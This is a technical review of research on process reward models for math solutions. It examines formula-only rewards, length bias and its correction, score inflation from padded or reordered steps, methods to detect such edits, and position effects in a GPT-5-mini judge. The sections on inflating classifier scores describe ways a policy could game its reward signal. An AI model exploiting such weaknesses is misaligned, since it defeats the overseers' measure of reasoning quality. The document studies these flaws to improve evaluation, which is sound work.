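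Deleting part of the input can't fully expose this cue, because the cue is a relation between two parts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows the general problem by adding a code to a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Each sentence contains half of the code, and the label can be read only from both halves together. A model given one sentence does no better than chance, which makes the dataset look clean, even though a model given both can score perfectly by reading the code. Similarly, one has to see both the pen question and the steps to tell whether their numbers match.

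### Reward models trained without the words

In an older experiment, *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model needs the explanatory words in a solution or only the formulas. They trained a separate model for each kind of input, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar input.

To separate the two, they split the work between two copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One copy wrote a thought, such as "find the total cost of the pens", with instructions not to calculate anything. The other carried it out: 4 × 3 = 12. Each step therefore had a verbal part and a mathematical part that the team could remove independently. (The separation may not be perfect. For GSM8K, the calculating copy had instructions to end each step with "The answer is" and a number.)

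The training data came from Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations of a solution and spends more effort on the promising ones. At each point, the search moves to the next step with the highest value of

c/N + √(log M / N)

where N is how often it has visited that step, c is how many of those visits led to a correct answer, and M is the number of visits to the step before. The first term favours steps that have worked well, and the second favours steps that the search has rarely tried. Ma's team ran 500 rounds per problem, then paired better steps with worse ones, keeping only pairs whose estimated values differed by more than 0.7. They trained the reward models to prefer the better step in each pair.

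They tested each reward model by letting it steer a new solution. The Llama model proposed five candidates for each next step, and the search kept the one with the highest score. Without a reward model, Llama solved 78.5% of the GSM8K problems and 31.2% of the MATH problems. The table shows its accuracy with reward models built on two different base models:

| Input to the reward model | DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH |
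| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All words and formulas so far | 86.2% | 38.6% | 82.9% | 35.6% |
| All formulas so far, no words | 85.8% | 39.6% | 83.8% | 35.1% |
| Newest formula only | 82.1% | 37.5% | 81.7% | 33.1% |
| All words and formulas so far, plus the next thought before its calculation | 79.4% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 31.4% |

Removing the words made no statistically significant difference in any of the four comparisons over 20 runs (p-values from 0.44 to 0.89). The words may still help, but any benefit was small next to the 4 to 8 points that the reward models added. The formula-only model also raised the accuracy of the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH from 48.5% to 54.1%.

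The earlier formulas did help. Ma and colleagues infer that the formula-only model can judge whether a new formula follows from the previous ones. In solution D, for example, the line "20 − 14 = 6" is correct arithmetic, and the error is visible only in the earlier "4 × 3 = 14". But a model that checked whether each number had appeared before would also benefit from the earlier formulas, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as Xu's.

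More surprisingly, the newest formula alone provided between 43% and 85% of the full-input model's gain, depending on the base model and the dataset. Some of this must come from arithmetic errors, which are visible in a single line. Some may come from progress, because a step closer to the end leaves fewer chances to go wrong and so tends to have a higher value whether or not its reasoning is better. Ma's team noticed that their reward models favoured shorter solutions, although nothing in the training data explicitly rewarded brevity. They attributed this to insufficient exploitation in the tree search (too little focus on steps that had already worked well) but left the question open.

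The poor results for next thoughts seem too weak to support the team's conclusion that reward models have difficulty judging logic expressed in words. The same thought can precede a right or a wrong calculation. If "find the total cost" led to 4 × 3 = 12 in one branch and 4 × 3 = 14 in another, no reader could tell from the thought which branch had the higher value, so part of the model's task was to predict mistakes that hadn't happened yet. The next-thought model also did as well as the newest-formula model in one case, with Qwen2-7B on GSM8K.

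### From tree-search preferences to step classifiers

Ma's results show what a model can learn from formulas, but not what a model uses when given both words and formulas. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* makes this distinction for language tasks generally, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats it for models that judge the failures of AI agents. The full-input model could have reached the same accuracy by relying heavily on the words. When Elazar's team tested models on datasets with known shortcuts in one part of the input, the models did not always use them.

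The training method also limits what we can conclude about step classifiers. A preference pair trains a model only to score one step higher than another. The usual loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the better and worse step and σ converts the difference into a probability. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score has no fixed meaning such as "probably correct" and no natural cutoff for rejecting a step. Ma's team describes its training only as contrastive learning, but this limitation applies to any method that learns purely from comparisons.

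The 0.7 threshold also leaves out close calls. The reward models learned from pairs such as a step that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time, where a single formula may well be enough to tell them apart. The preferences and the test were both based on final answers, so a model that rewarded an invalid step leading to the right result would not have been penalized.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Xu's full set of edits on newer step classifiers, or Ma's comparison using step labels instead of preferences. Using step labels would be a much harder test of the formula-only approach, because human labellers can mark a step wrong for a false verbal claim or a missing justification, which may not appear in the formulas.

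## Longer wording for the same step

Ma's reward models chose steps about as well when they were given no explanatory words. Two studies of the opposite edit, adding words, found different effects. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported that step classifiers give higher scores to longer versions of the same step. (This Zheng did not lead ProcessBench or MedPRMBench.) In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues found that scores barely changed, falling slightly.

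Reward models for chat assistants were already known to favour longer responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 responses with one such model and found a strong correlation between score and length. But longer responses may also contain more useful content, so isolating the effect of length requires an edit that preserves meaning.

### The length test in CoLD

Zheng's team took solutions that three language models had already written for problems in MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GSM-Plus (grade-school word problems). They lengthened the steps either by repeating the text or by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite it. They told DeepSeek-V3 to expand the text slightly, keep the same number of steps and leave mistakes uncorrected. In the pen problem, "4 × 3 = 12" might become "To find the total cost, we multiply the 4 pens by the price of 3 dollars each, which gives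 12 dollars."

The team scored the original and rewritten steps with the same classifier and plotted score against length. They report that the longer steps consistently scored higher. They don't name the classifier, and they don't give the number of steps or the average change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The rewriting also changes more than length. In a published example, "Figure out r" becomes "Determine the value of r", which is more formal but hardly longer. DeepSeek rewrites the whole solution at once, so a later step may score differently because earlier steps have changed.

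### Subtracting the effect of length

The proposed remedy starts from a causal picture. A step S has a length L and a degree of logical correctness C, and both affect the classifier's prediction P. Other features, such as fluency, affect P too, but the team treats them as minor. The aim is to keep the effect of C and remove the effect of L:

effect of content = P(c, ℓ) − P(c\*, ℓ)

The first term is the actual score of a step with content c and length ℓ. The second is the score of a step with the same length but no correct content, c\*. Such a step can't be observed, so a second model has to estimate its score. The corrected score is

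r\*(x) = r_θ(x) · σ(b_φ(x + 𝒩)) − c · σ(b_φ(x + 𝒩)) − α · ℓ(x)

where

- x is the prefix that ends with the step being scored;
- r_θ(x) is the classifier's ordinary score, between 0 and 1, and θ stands for the classifier's trainable parameters;
- b_φ is the bias estimator, a small language model with parameters φ;
- 𝒩 is random noise added to the estimator's input;
- σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
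- c sets the strength of the bias correction (a different c from the content in the previous formula);
- ℓ(x) is the length of the step in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads;
- α is the penalty per token.

The noise is meant to stop the estimator from evaluating the mathematics. It replaces each token with one up to five places away in the model's vocabulary list, which scrambles the words but keeps the number of tokens the same. Without the noise, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 49.2% to 47.2%.

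The formula is easier to read as (r_θ − c) · σ(b_φ) − α · ℓ. The worked example below uses c = 1.1 and α = 0.0001, which worked well in the paper. The other numbers are invented, though the bias estimates are similar to those in the paper's example.

| Step | Classifier's score | Bias estimate, σ(b_φ) | Tokens | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely valid, short wording | 0.80 | 0.25 | 10 | −0.076 |
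| Likely valid, long wording | 0.85 | 0.30 | 30 | −0.078 |
| Doubtful, short wording | 0.30 | 0.25 | 10 | −0.201 |
| Doubtful, long wording | 0.30 | 0.30 | 30 | −0.243 |

For the first row, the calculation is (0.80 − 1.1) × 0.25 − 0.0001 × 10 = −0.076. The longer wording scored 0.05 higher before the correction, which removes that advantage. The corrected scores are negative, so they can't be read as probabilities, but they can still be used to rank solutions.

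In the last two rows, the classifier gave both wordings the same score, but the correction has the side effect of lowering the longer one's score by 0.042 more than the shorter one's. The correction multiplies the bias estimate by r_θ − c, so it lowers scores most on steps the classifier already scored low.

The choice of c can also reverse the correction. At c = 0.7, which worked best for one of the three solution writers, r_θ − c is positive for any step scored above 0.7, so a higher bias estimate raises that step's corrected score.

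### Training the two models together

The full method trains the classifier and the bias estimator jointly, with the loss

L = L_CE + λ_r ρ_r² − λ_b ρ_b²

Here ρ_r is the correlation between the classifier's score and step length, and ρ_b is the correlation between the estimator's output and step length. Minimising the loss pushes ρ_r towards zero and strengthens ρ_b, so the estimator should capture the effect of length. The weights are λ_r = 0.1 and λ_b = 0.5.

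L_CE is the cross-entropy between the product r_θ · σ(b_φ) and the step labels. Zheng's team assumes that the labels partly favour long steps, so they train the product to fit the biased labels and apply the subtraction only when the model scores new solutions.

The published loss has two weaknesses. It squares ρ_b, so an estimator whose output falls with length satisfies it as well as one whose output rises. An estimator whose output falls could make the correction favour long steps. The cross-entropy term also passes the product through a second sigmoid. If r_θ lies between 0 and 1, the resulting probability can only range from 0.50 to 0.73, even for an obviously wrong step. The actual code may use an unbounded score instead.

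A cheaper version leaves the classifier unchanged and trains only the estimator, which took about three hours on one consumer graphics card.

### Accuracy and length

The team trained a classifier from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K and used it to choose among 16 solutions per problem, ranking them by their lowest step score. These are averages over MATH500 and GSM-Plus, before and after the full correction:

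| Writer of the solutions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length before | Length after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 57.9% | 61.5% | 440 | 258 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2% | 49.3% | 445 | 308 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8% | 45.9% | 350 | 276 |

The fall in length is less impressive than it looks because eight of the 16 candidates are lengthened versions of the other eight, with the same content. A classifier can choose a much shorter solution just by preferring an original to its longer copy. The paper also doesn't give the average length of the candidates, so it isn't clear whether the uncorrected classifier favoured long solutions or chose without regard to length.

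Choosing an original over its copy can't change the final answer, so something else must explain the accuracy gains. The gains also vary with the model that generated the solutions. On MATH500, the correction added 22 correct answers out of 500 with Llama's solutions but only one with MetaMath's. It also raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.6% on solutions from DeepSeek-v3.1, a much stronger model.

Removing parts of the method gives these averages for the Llama solutions:

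| Parts used | Accuracy | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint training, estimator and penalty | 61.5% | 258 |
| Joint training and estimator | 60.7% | 366 |
| Estimator and penalty | 60.1% | 315 |
| Estimator only | 58.2% | 414 |
| Penalty only | 58.2% | 398 |
| None | 57.9% | 440 |

Joint training contributes most of the accuracy gain beyond what the separate parts achieve, while the penalty does much of the shortening.

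The first version of the paper, from July 2025, tested only the team's own classifier and a Math-Shepherd classifier. The revision adds four classifiers and comparisons with five older correction methods. It also reports a check of 300 rewritten pairs, in which people judged that 95.3% kept their meaning. The main accuracy figures did not change.

The ablations are less consistent. The first version reports 44.8% for the penalty alone on the Llama solutions to MATH500, the same as with no correction. The revision reports 44.8% in one table and 43.2% in another. Its ablation for MetaMath also lists the uncorrected accuracy on MATH500 as 30.4%, which is the MuggleMath figure. The main results list 37.0%, so the gain appears to be 6.8 points in the ablation when it should be 0.2.

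The revision also reports a ProcessBench F1 of 60.9, compared with 56.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which uses the same base model and human labels. But the table omits the team's own classifier before correction, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

### Almost no change in a later test

Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o make ProcessBench solutions wordier, and separately had it shorten and rephrase them. They then scored the solutions with two classifiers. The table shows the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets:

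| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |

Every edit lowered the score slightly, whether it added or removed words. If these classifiers rewarded length, adding words should have raised the score. The small drop is probably an effect of rewriting in general, perhaps because rewritten text is less like the classifiers' training data. The team concludes that these classifiers are largely free of the length bias seen in outcome reward models.

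The two tests differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Zheng and colleagues | Tiwari and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | Not named for the length plot | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
| Rewriting model | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
| Score recorded | Each step | Whole solution: lowest step for Qwen, last step for Skywork |
| Check on meaning | People checked a sample of 300 pairs | GPT-4o checked every pair, and people reviewed those whose score moved by more than 0.5 |

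The classifier is an obvious possible cause, because length bias varies in strength. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.37 for outcome reward models before any correction.

How each team recorded the score could matter just as much. Suppose longer wording changes three step scores from 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 to 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98. The average rises by 0.04, but the minimum stays at 0.70. Skywork's last-step score can also miss the effect of longer wording, because the answer line may change little when the rest of the solution gets wordier.

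Scores near 1 also have little room to rise, and Qwen's 7B classifier accepts most correct steps. If longer wording raises a step's score only from 0.990 to 0.995, the odds of "correct" still roughly double, from 99:1 to 199:1. Reporting the change in log-odds would show such effects.

The checks on meaning probably explain less. If the 4.7% of pairs that failed the check in *CoLD* each gained 0.5, they would raise the average by only about 0.02. Tiwari's manual review could bias the result the other way, since it covered only pairs with large score changes and removed those with a confounding factor. But it would have had to remove many pairs to hide a substantial average effect.

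The two results may also conflict less than they seem. Best-of-16 picks the highest-scoring candidate, however small the gap. In the jointly trained version, adding the penalty cut the average length from 366 to 258. At α = 0.0001, the penalty for 50 extra tokens in a step is only 0.005, equivalent to about 0.02 of the raw score if the bias estimate is 0.3. Many of the candidates were therefore probably nearly tied, and a length effect too small to matter in Tiwari's averages could determine which one was selected.

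In the revised *CoLD*, a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM classifier selected MetaMath solutions to MATH500 with an average length of 649, while Math-Shepherd's classifier selected solutions averaging 381 from the same candidates. This suggests that the two classifiers treat length differently, but it doesn't show that Qwen's scores rise when only the wording gets longer. Qwen's classifier may instead give higher scores to solutions with more detail.

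One could settle the disagreement by lengthening a single step at a time, leaving the earlier steps unchanged, and scoring every version with all the classifiers from both studies. Each step would also need a rewording of about the same length as the original. If only the longer version scores higher than the original, length is the likely cause. If both versions score higher, the classifier is responding to the rewriter's style. Recording both step scores and whole-solution scores would show whether the aggregation rule hides the effect. Tiwari and colleagues released their edited solutions, so rescoring them step by step would be an easy start. Adding whole new steps needs a separate test because it changes the number of scores as well as the length.

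### Steps that are long for a reason

A difficult step may need more words because it covers several cases or justifies an assumption. A penalty on every token lowers its score even if each word is necessary. The following accuracies, averaged over MATH500 and GSM-Plus, show what happened when Zheng's team varied the penalty:

| Penalty per token (α) | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
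| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction of any kind | 57.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| 0.0001 | 61.5% | 49.3% | 45.9% |
| 0.001 | 60.6% | 47.9% | 44.4% |
| 0.01 | 56.8% | 40.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.1 | 53.7% | 35.3% | 32.6% |

At α = 0.01, a 100-token step loses a full point, which is the whole range of the classifier's ordinary score. Accuracy then falls below the uncorrected level for all three writers. The classifier must be ranking shorter solutions with wrong answers above longer ones with right answers, because ranking originals above their longer copies can't lower accuracy.

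The default penalty is much smaller, and a valid 200-token derivation loses only 0.018 more than a 20-token step. But the bias estimate lowers the score further, and the worked example showed that it lowers a long step's score most when the classifier's prediction is already uncertain. A hard but valid step is likely to be both long and uncertain, and under the minimum rule it can determine the score of the whole solution.

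Joint training has a related problem: it discourages any correlation between score and length, even a justified one. Suppose valid steps average 60 tokens and invalid ones 40, the two are equally common, and lengths within each group have a standard deviation of 20. A perfect classifier's scores would then have a correlation of 0.45 with length. With λ_r = 0.1, the penalty would be about 0.02, which would push the model mildly away from the correct scores.

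For outcome reward models, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) learns a curve relating length to reward instead of penalizing every token by the same amount. Such corrections can also make length bias worse. In one case in *One Bias After Another*, a correction raised the correlation used to measure the bias from 0.37 to 0.44.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, train on generated pairs of responses designed to separate content from verbosity. For a step classifier, the equivalent would be to give the same label to a short and a long wording of the same step. This would teach the model to ignore padding without penalising a long derivation, as long as the rewriting model doesn't fix or introduce mistakes.

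## Extra steps and reordered steps

Adding a step gives the aggregation rule another score to combine, whereas lengthening an existing step does not. Moving a step changes the prefix from which the classifier scores it. *EST-PRM* (Shihab et al., June 2026) tests the effects of adding steps, reordering steps, and adding confident phrases.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems from MATH-500, GSM8K and PRMBench. In half of the 5,000 solutions, the same model then inserted an error near the middle and carried it through to a wrong answer. After unreadable outputs and some invalid edits were removed, 4,687 solutions remained.

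Illustrating reordering requires two independent steps, so in this version of the pen problem Ana also buys 2 notebooks at 1 dollar each and gets 6 dollars in change.

| Edit | Solution |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4 × 3 = 12; 2 × 1 = 2; 12 + 2 = 14; 20 − 14 = 6 |
| Redundant steps | 4 × 3 = 12; "Let me restate: the pens cost 12"; 2 × 1 = 2; 12 + 2 = 14; 20 − 14 = 6 |
| Reordering | 2 × 1 = 2; 4 × 3 = 12; 12 + 2 = 14; 20 − 14 = 6 |
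| Confident phrases | Clearly, 4 × 3 = 12; obviously, 2 × 1 = 2; trivially, 12 + 2 = 14; by definition, 20 − 14 = 6 |

To reorder the steps, a program tracks which step defines each variable and keeps that step ahead of any step that uses it. Within that limit, it either reverses the steps or moves the highest-scoring one to the front or the back.

### Lost correlation and inflated scores

The team compares each solution's score with a label Y, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One measure is the loss of correlation,

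Δρ = ρ(score before the edit, Y) − ρ(score after the edit, Y)

where ρ is Pearson's correlation. The other is the inflation rate, the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value.

The number of inflated solutions and the correlation can change independently. If every score rose by 20%, every solution would count as inflated, but the correlation would stay the same because uniform rescaling doesn't affect it. An edit that randomly moved scores up or down by 5% would usually lower the correlation without making any solution count as inflated.

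The inflation rate also depends on the starting scores. A solution that starts above 0.91 can't count as inflated because no score exceeds 1, while one that starts at 0.10 only needs to rise by slightly more than 0.01.

### What averaging does by itself

*EST-PRM* averages the step scores for all five classifiers. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and someone adds m steps with an average score of a. If the original steps keep their scores, the new average is

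(k·r̄ + m·a) / (k + m)

and subtracting r̄ gives the change:

m/(k + m) × (a − r̄)

The score therefore rises whenever the added steps score above the original solution's average. For example, adding two steps that score 0.9 to four that average 0.6 raises the score to (2.4 + 1.8)/6 = 0.7. The solution counts as inflated because of this 17% rise, even though the classifier's scores for the original steps are unchanged.

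Other aggregation rules behave differently. Here the four original scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the two added steps come before the last one:

| Rule | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.095 | 0.077 |
| Last step | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the original scores stay fixed, extra steps can raise the mean but never the minimum or the product.

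In practice the original scores may not stay fixed, because each added step becomes part of the prefix for the steps after it. If the original steps now average r̄′, the full change is

[m(a − r̄) + k(r̄′ − r̄)] / (k + m)

The m term comes from averaging in the new scores, and the k term comes from the classifier rescoring the old steps. Only the k term shows that the padding changed how the classifier judges the old steps. The published results don't separate the two, so a high inflation rate may come more from averaging than from the classifier. The Qwen team combined step scores by taking their product for its main Best-of-8 results, and Math-Shepherd used the minimum.

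### Results for five classifiers

The table shows each model's correlation with final-answer correctness before any edit, then how much of it each edit removes:

| Model | Before | Redundant steps | Reordering | Confident phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
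| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The inflation rates for the five classifiers were:

| Classifier | Redundant steps | Reordering | Confident phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
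| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Reordering steps lowers Math-Shepherd's correlation by 40% and is also the most damaging edit for Skywork. Redundant steps do the most damage to the Qwen and DeepSeek classifiers. RLHFlow's correlation changes little, but it was only 0.100 to begin with, so the small changes aren't evidence of robustness. That starting value is suspiciously low for a set where half the solutions contain planted errors, so the study may have misread this model's scores.

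Redundant steps inflate 47.6% of the Qwen classifier's scores but reduce its correlation by only about a fifth. Averaging step scores can produce this combination. If every solution has four steps and gains two that each score 0.9, a solution's score goes from S to (2/3)S + 0.3. Every solution that started below about 0.69 then counts as inflated, but the correlation doesn't change. Real solutions differ in length and in the scores of their added steps, so the correlation falls somewhat.

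The inflated solutions are probably mostly the flawed ones. Qwen's classifier already scores most correct steps close to 1, so their scores have little room to rise, and the share of solutions inflated (47.6%) is close to the share with planted errors. *EST-PRM* doesn't report inflation separately for right and wrong answers, so its results can't confirm this.

The loss from redundant steps was somewhat larger for Qwen on GSM8K (0.108), where solutions are shorter. This also fits the averaging formula, because two extra steps make up a third of the scores when added to a four-step solution but only a sixth when added to a ten-step one.

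Adding redundant restatements lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.027 but removed a third of its correlation. Neutral filler reduced the correlation by only 0.012, so the number of steps can't be the whole cause, and something about the restatements themselves seems to matter.

Confident phrases had little effect on any model. This agrees with the results on *PRMBench*, where the 72B Qwen classifier detected confident falsehoods more often than any other kind of error.

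### A perfect classifier would also look vulnerable

Because the prefix convention counts every step after an error as wrong, the average score of a flawed solution depends on how many sound steps come before the error. These are the scores a perfect step classifier would give if Ana's solution contained the error 4 × 3 = 14:

| Flawed solution | Step scores | Mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
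| 4 × 3 = 14; 2 × 1 = 2; 14 + 2 = 16; 20 − 16 = 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × 1 = 2; 4 × 3 = 14; 14 + 2 = 16; 20 − 16 = 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 × 1 = 2; "So the notebooks cost 2"; 4 × 3 = 14; 14 + 2 = 16; 20 − 16 = 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Reordering and padding both raise the mean step score, even though the classifier makes no mistakes. Using the minimum step score instead would avoid this problem. Testing only sound solutions would also avoid it, because a perfect classifier would give every step a 1 both before and after a valid edit.

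This effect may explain part of Math-Shepherd's loss. After reordering, its scores for flawed solutions drifted upwards, while those for correct solutions stayed roughly where they were. Shihab's team instead explains the loss as random noise. If an edit adds noise that is unrelated to both the original score and correctness, the correlation shrinks to

ρ × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

where σ_S is the standard deviation of the original scores and σ_η that of the noise. To reduce 0.381 to 0.229, the noise would need a standard deviation about a third larger than that of the original scores. The drift also contradicts the assumption, since a change that mainly affects flawed solutions is related to correctness.

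Changing where steps begin and end, without adding content, would be a cleaner test of step count. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by merging steps, splitting them and inserting noise in ProcessBench solutions. An ordinary left-to-right classifier lost about 7.5% of its F1 on average. This small loss can't come from averaging scores across steps, because the test only requires finding the first wrong step.

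### When reordering breaks a solution

Swapping "4 × 3 = 12" and "2 × 1 = 2" is harmless because neither line uses the other's result. But moving "20 − 14 = 6" to the top, before any line has established the 14, creates the kind of flaw that Sun's team wanted classifiers to reject.

Steps can also depend on each other through their wording. "Substitute this into the equation above" changes its meaning if a different equation now comes just before it, and a step that follows "suppose n is even" may be false if it moves ahead of that assumption. A program that tracks only variables and definitions can miss these dependencies. It can also miss dependencies between plain numbers, as in the pen solution, where no line names a variable.

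Three annotators reviewed a sample of 500 edited solutions for *EST-PRM* and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with redundant steps and 1.1% of those with confident phrases. They also found that 5.9% of the reordered solutions no longer had the same final answer, although the method was supposed to guarantee that the answer stayed the same.

The team reports filtering out invalid solutions, but at least 250 invalid reorderings probably remained in the test. If 11.3% of all 5,000 reorderings were invalid, there were about 565 invalid solutions, and the team removed only 313 solutions for any reason.

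Correctness is judged by the final answer, so a solution whose reordered steps no longer follow logically is still labeled "correct" if its answer is right. A classifier that rightly gives such a solution a lower score will correlate less with the labels. Invalid reorderings probably don't explain most of Math-Shepherd's loss of correlation, though, because they should have lowered its scores, but its average score rose by 0.021.

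As a control, the team also planned to reorder steps at random, ignoring dependencies, but the paper gives no result for it. Without that result, the Qwen classifier's small loss of 0.035 is hard to interpret. The loss may be small because the classifier can tell that the valid reorderings are harmless, or because its scores depend little on order even when order matters.

There is also disagreement about how to score redundant steps. *EST-PRM* treats them as harmless, while *PRMBench* counts them as errors to detect. A classifier that gives restatements high scores does badly on PRMBench, and padding can inflate a solution's score when step scores are averaged. One that gives them low scores does well on PRMBench, but padding then lowers the average score of a good solution. Labels could at least distinguish redundant steps from incorrect ones. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional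 Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) instructed their labelling model to mark steps that are valid but don't help as "unnecessary" rather than incorrect.

### Attempts to detect the edits

Shihab's team tried three ways of using Math-Shepherd's scores to flag edited solutions and measured each by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edited solution as more suspicious than a random unedited one (0.5 is chance).

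The best method takes the lower of Math-Shepherd's score and a prompted Llama model's score, and reaches 0.72. It flags 19% of solutions with redundant steps and 34% of reordered solutions, while wrongly flagging 5% to 6% of unedited ones. Subtracting 0.02 from the score for each step reaches only 0.63.

Both methods flag a solution when its adjusted score is more than 10% above a score for the original version. Someone who receives a padded solution from a language model normally has no original to compare it with, so even these modest results may not hold in practice.

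The third method, which flags scores outside the normal range, reaches 0.53 and catches essentially no edited solutions. The paper attributes this to edited scores staying within that range. But the published rule flags unusually low scores, and inflation raises scores, so the rule was badly suited to the task.

### Finding early and late errors

Reordering steps changes both a step's position and its context, so it can't show whether a classifier relies on position itself. Several studies instead measured how well models detect errors at different points in a solution.

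Chen and colleagues compared two models on PRMBench errors. They trained a step classifier on a language model's verdicts about whether each step was correct, and a value model to predict whether the solution would succeed. The step classifier was better at finding early errors, and the value model was better at finding late ones. Difficulty alone can't explain this crossover, because if late errors were harder to find, both models should have done worse on them.

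Value models probably detect late errors better than early ones because of what their labels mean. After an early mistake, a model continuing the solution has many chances to recover, so the value may stay fairly high. After a late mistake, it has fewer chances, so the value falls further. A value model can therefore show this pattern without using position as a cue.

This would also explain why Math-Shepherd improved at later positions in the original PRMBench results, but it wouldn't explain why ReasonEval-7B also improved, since that model was trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

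Both sets of results show how often a model rejects wrong steps at each position, but not how often it rejects correct ones. A model whose scores fall steadily through every solution would therefore seem to get better at finding late errors, even as it rejected more correct steps. Math-Shepherd may be such a model, since it rejects many correct steps.

Chen's team also built BiRM, which has one output for correctness and another for value. Its score for a partial solution is

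f = g + βh

where g combines the correctness scores so far, h estimates the chance of success and β sets the weight of h. BiRM detected errors better than either separate model throughout the solutions. When it chose among 512 solutions from a 7B Qwen model, it got 63.4% of MATH-500 problems right, compared with 58.4% for the step classifier. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since the team used a different β for each benchmark and base model.

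A classifier's scores also depend on how much of the solution it has read. Zhang and colleagues trained one classifier to read the steps forwards and another to read them backwards, then measured how far each model's scores were from Math-Shepherd's labels. The forward model made smaller errors near the end of a solution and the backward model near the beginning, where each had already read most of the steps.

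Both models did worst around the middle, close to where the first mistake occurs on average (52% of the way through). The labels typically switch from correct to incorrect there, so those steps are the hardest to score. If later steps were always harder, both models should have done worst at the end.

The effect of an error's position also depends on the task. In *MPBench* (2025), a test on problems that combine text and images, models judged individual steps about equally well wherever the error occurred, and sometimes better when it came later. When they had to search for a correct reasoning path, performance generally fell as the error came later. The paper suggests that extra context may make models more confident about later steps, but doesn't test this.

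### A judge that rejects late steps

The clearest position effect comes from a prompted judge, not a step classifier. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, had GPT-5-mini judge 594,690 steps from PRM800K and compared its verdicts with the human labels:

| Part of the solution | Humans accept | GPT-5-mini accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First fifth | 89.7% | 92.4% |
| Second fifth | 92.3% | 88.3% |
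| Third fifth | 92.3% | 82.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 91.2% | 74.1% |
| Last fifth | 92.1% | 59.9% |

Humans accept late steps about as often as early ones, so late steps are not wrong more often, though they could still be harder to check. Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest three causes: doubts accumulate over a long solution, the judge confuses a step's soundness with the correctness of the final answer, and later steps are longer and more complex.

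Length can't explain most of the effect. GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate is about 30 points too low on steps longer than 200 characters, but the whole dataset has only about 18,000 of these, while the last fifth has 48,217 steps of any length. Even if every long step were in the last fifth, the acceptance rate on the shorter steps there would still have to be about 33 points too low.

The mix of step types doesn't explain it either, because the judge becomes stricter within every type. On restatements, its acceptance rate goes from 9.7 points above the human rate in the first fifth to 43.9 points below it in the last. Repeating a result takes no difficult calculation, so the complexity of the step is unlikely to explain this change.

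Accumulated doubt is more plausible, and it doesn't require the judge to use position. Suppose each sound step has a 4% chance of causing the judge to misclassify the solution as flawed, and the judge then rejects everything that follows. After 12 steps, it would accept only 0.96¹² ≈ 61% of sound solutions. It would reject a late restatement as often as a late calculation, because the rejection would result from an earlier step.

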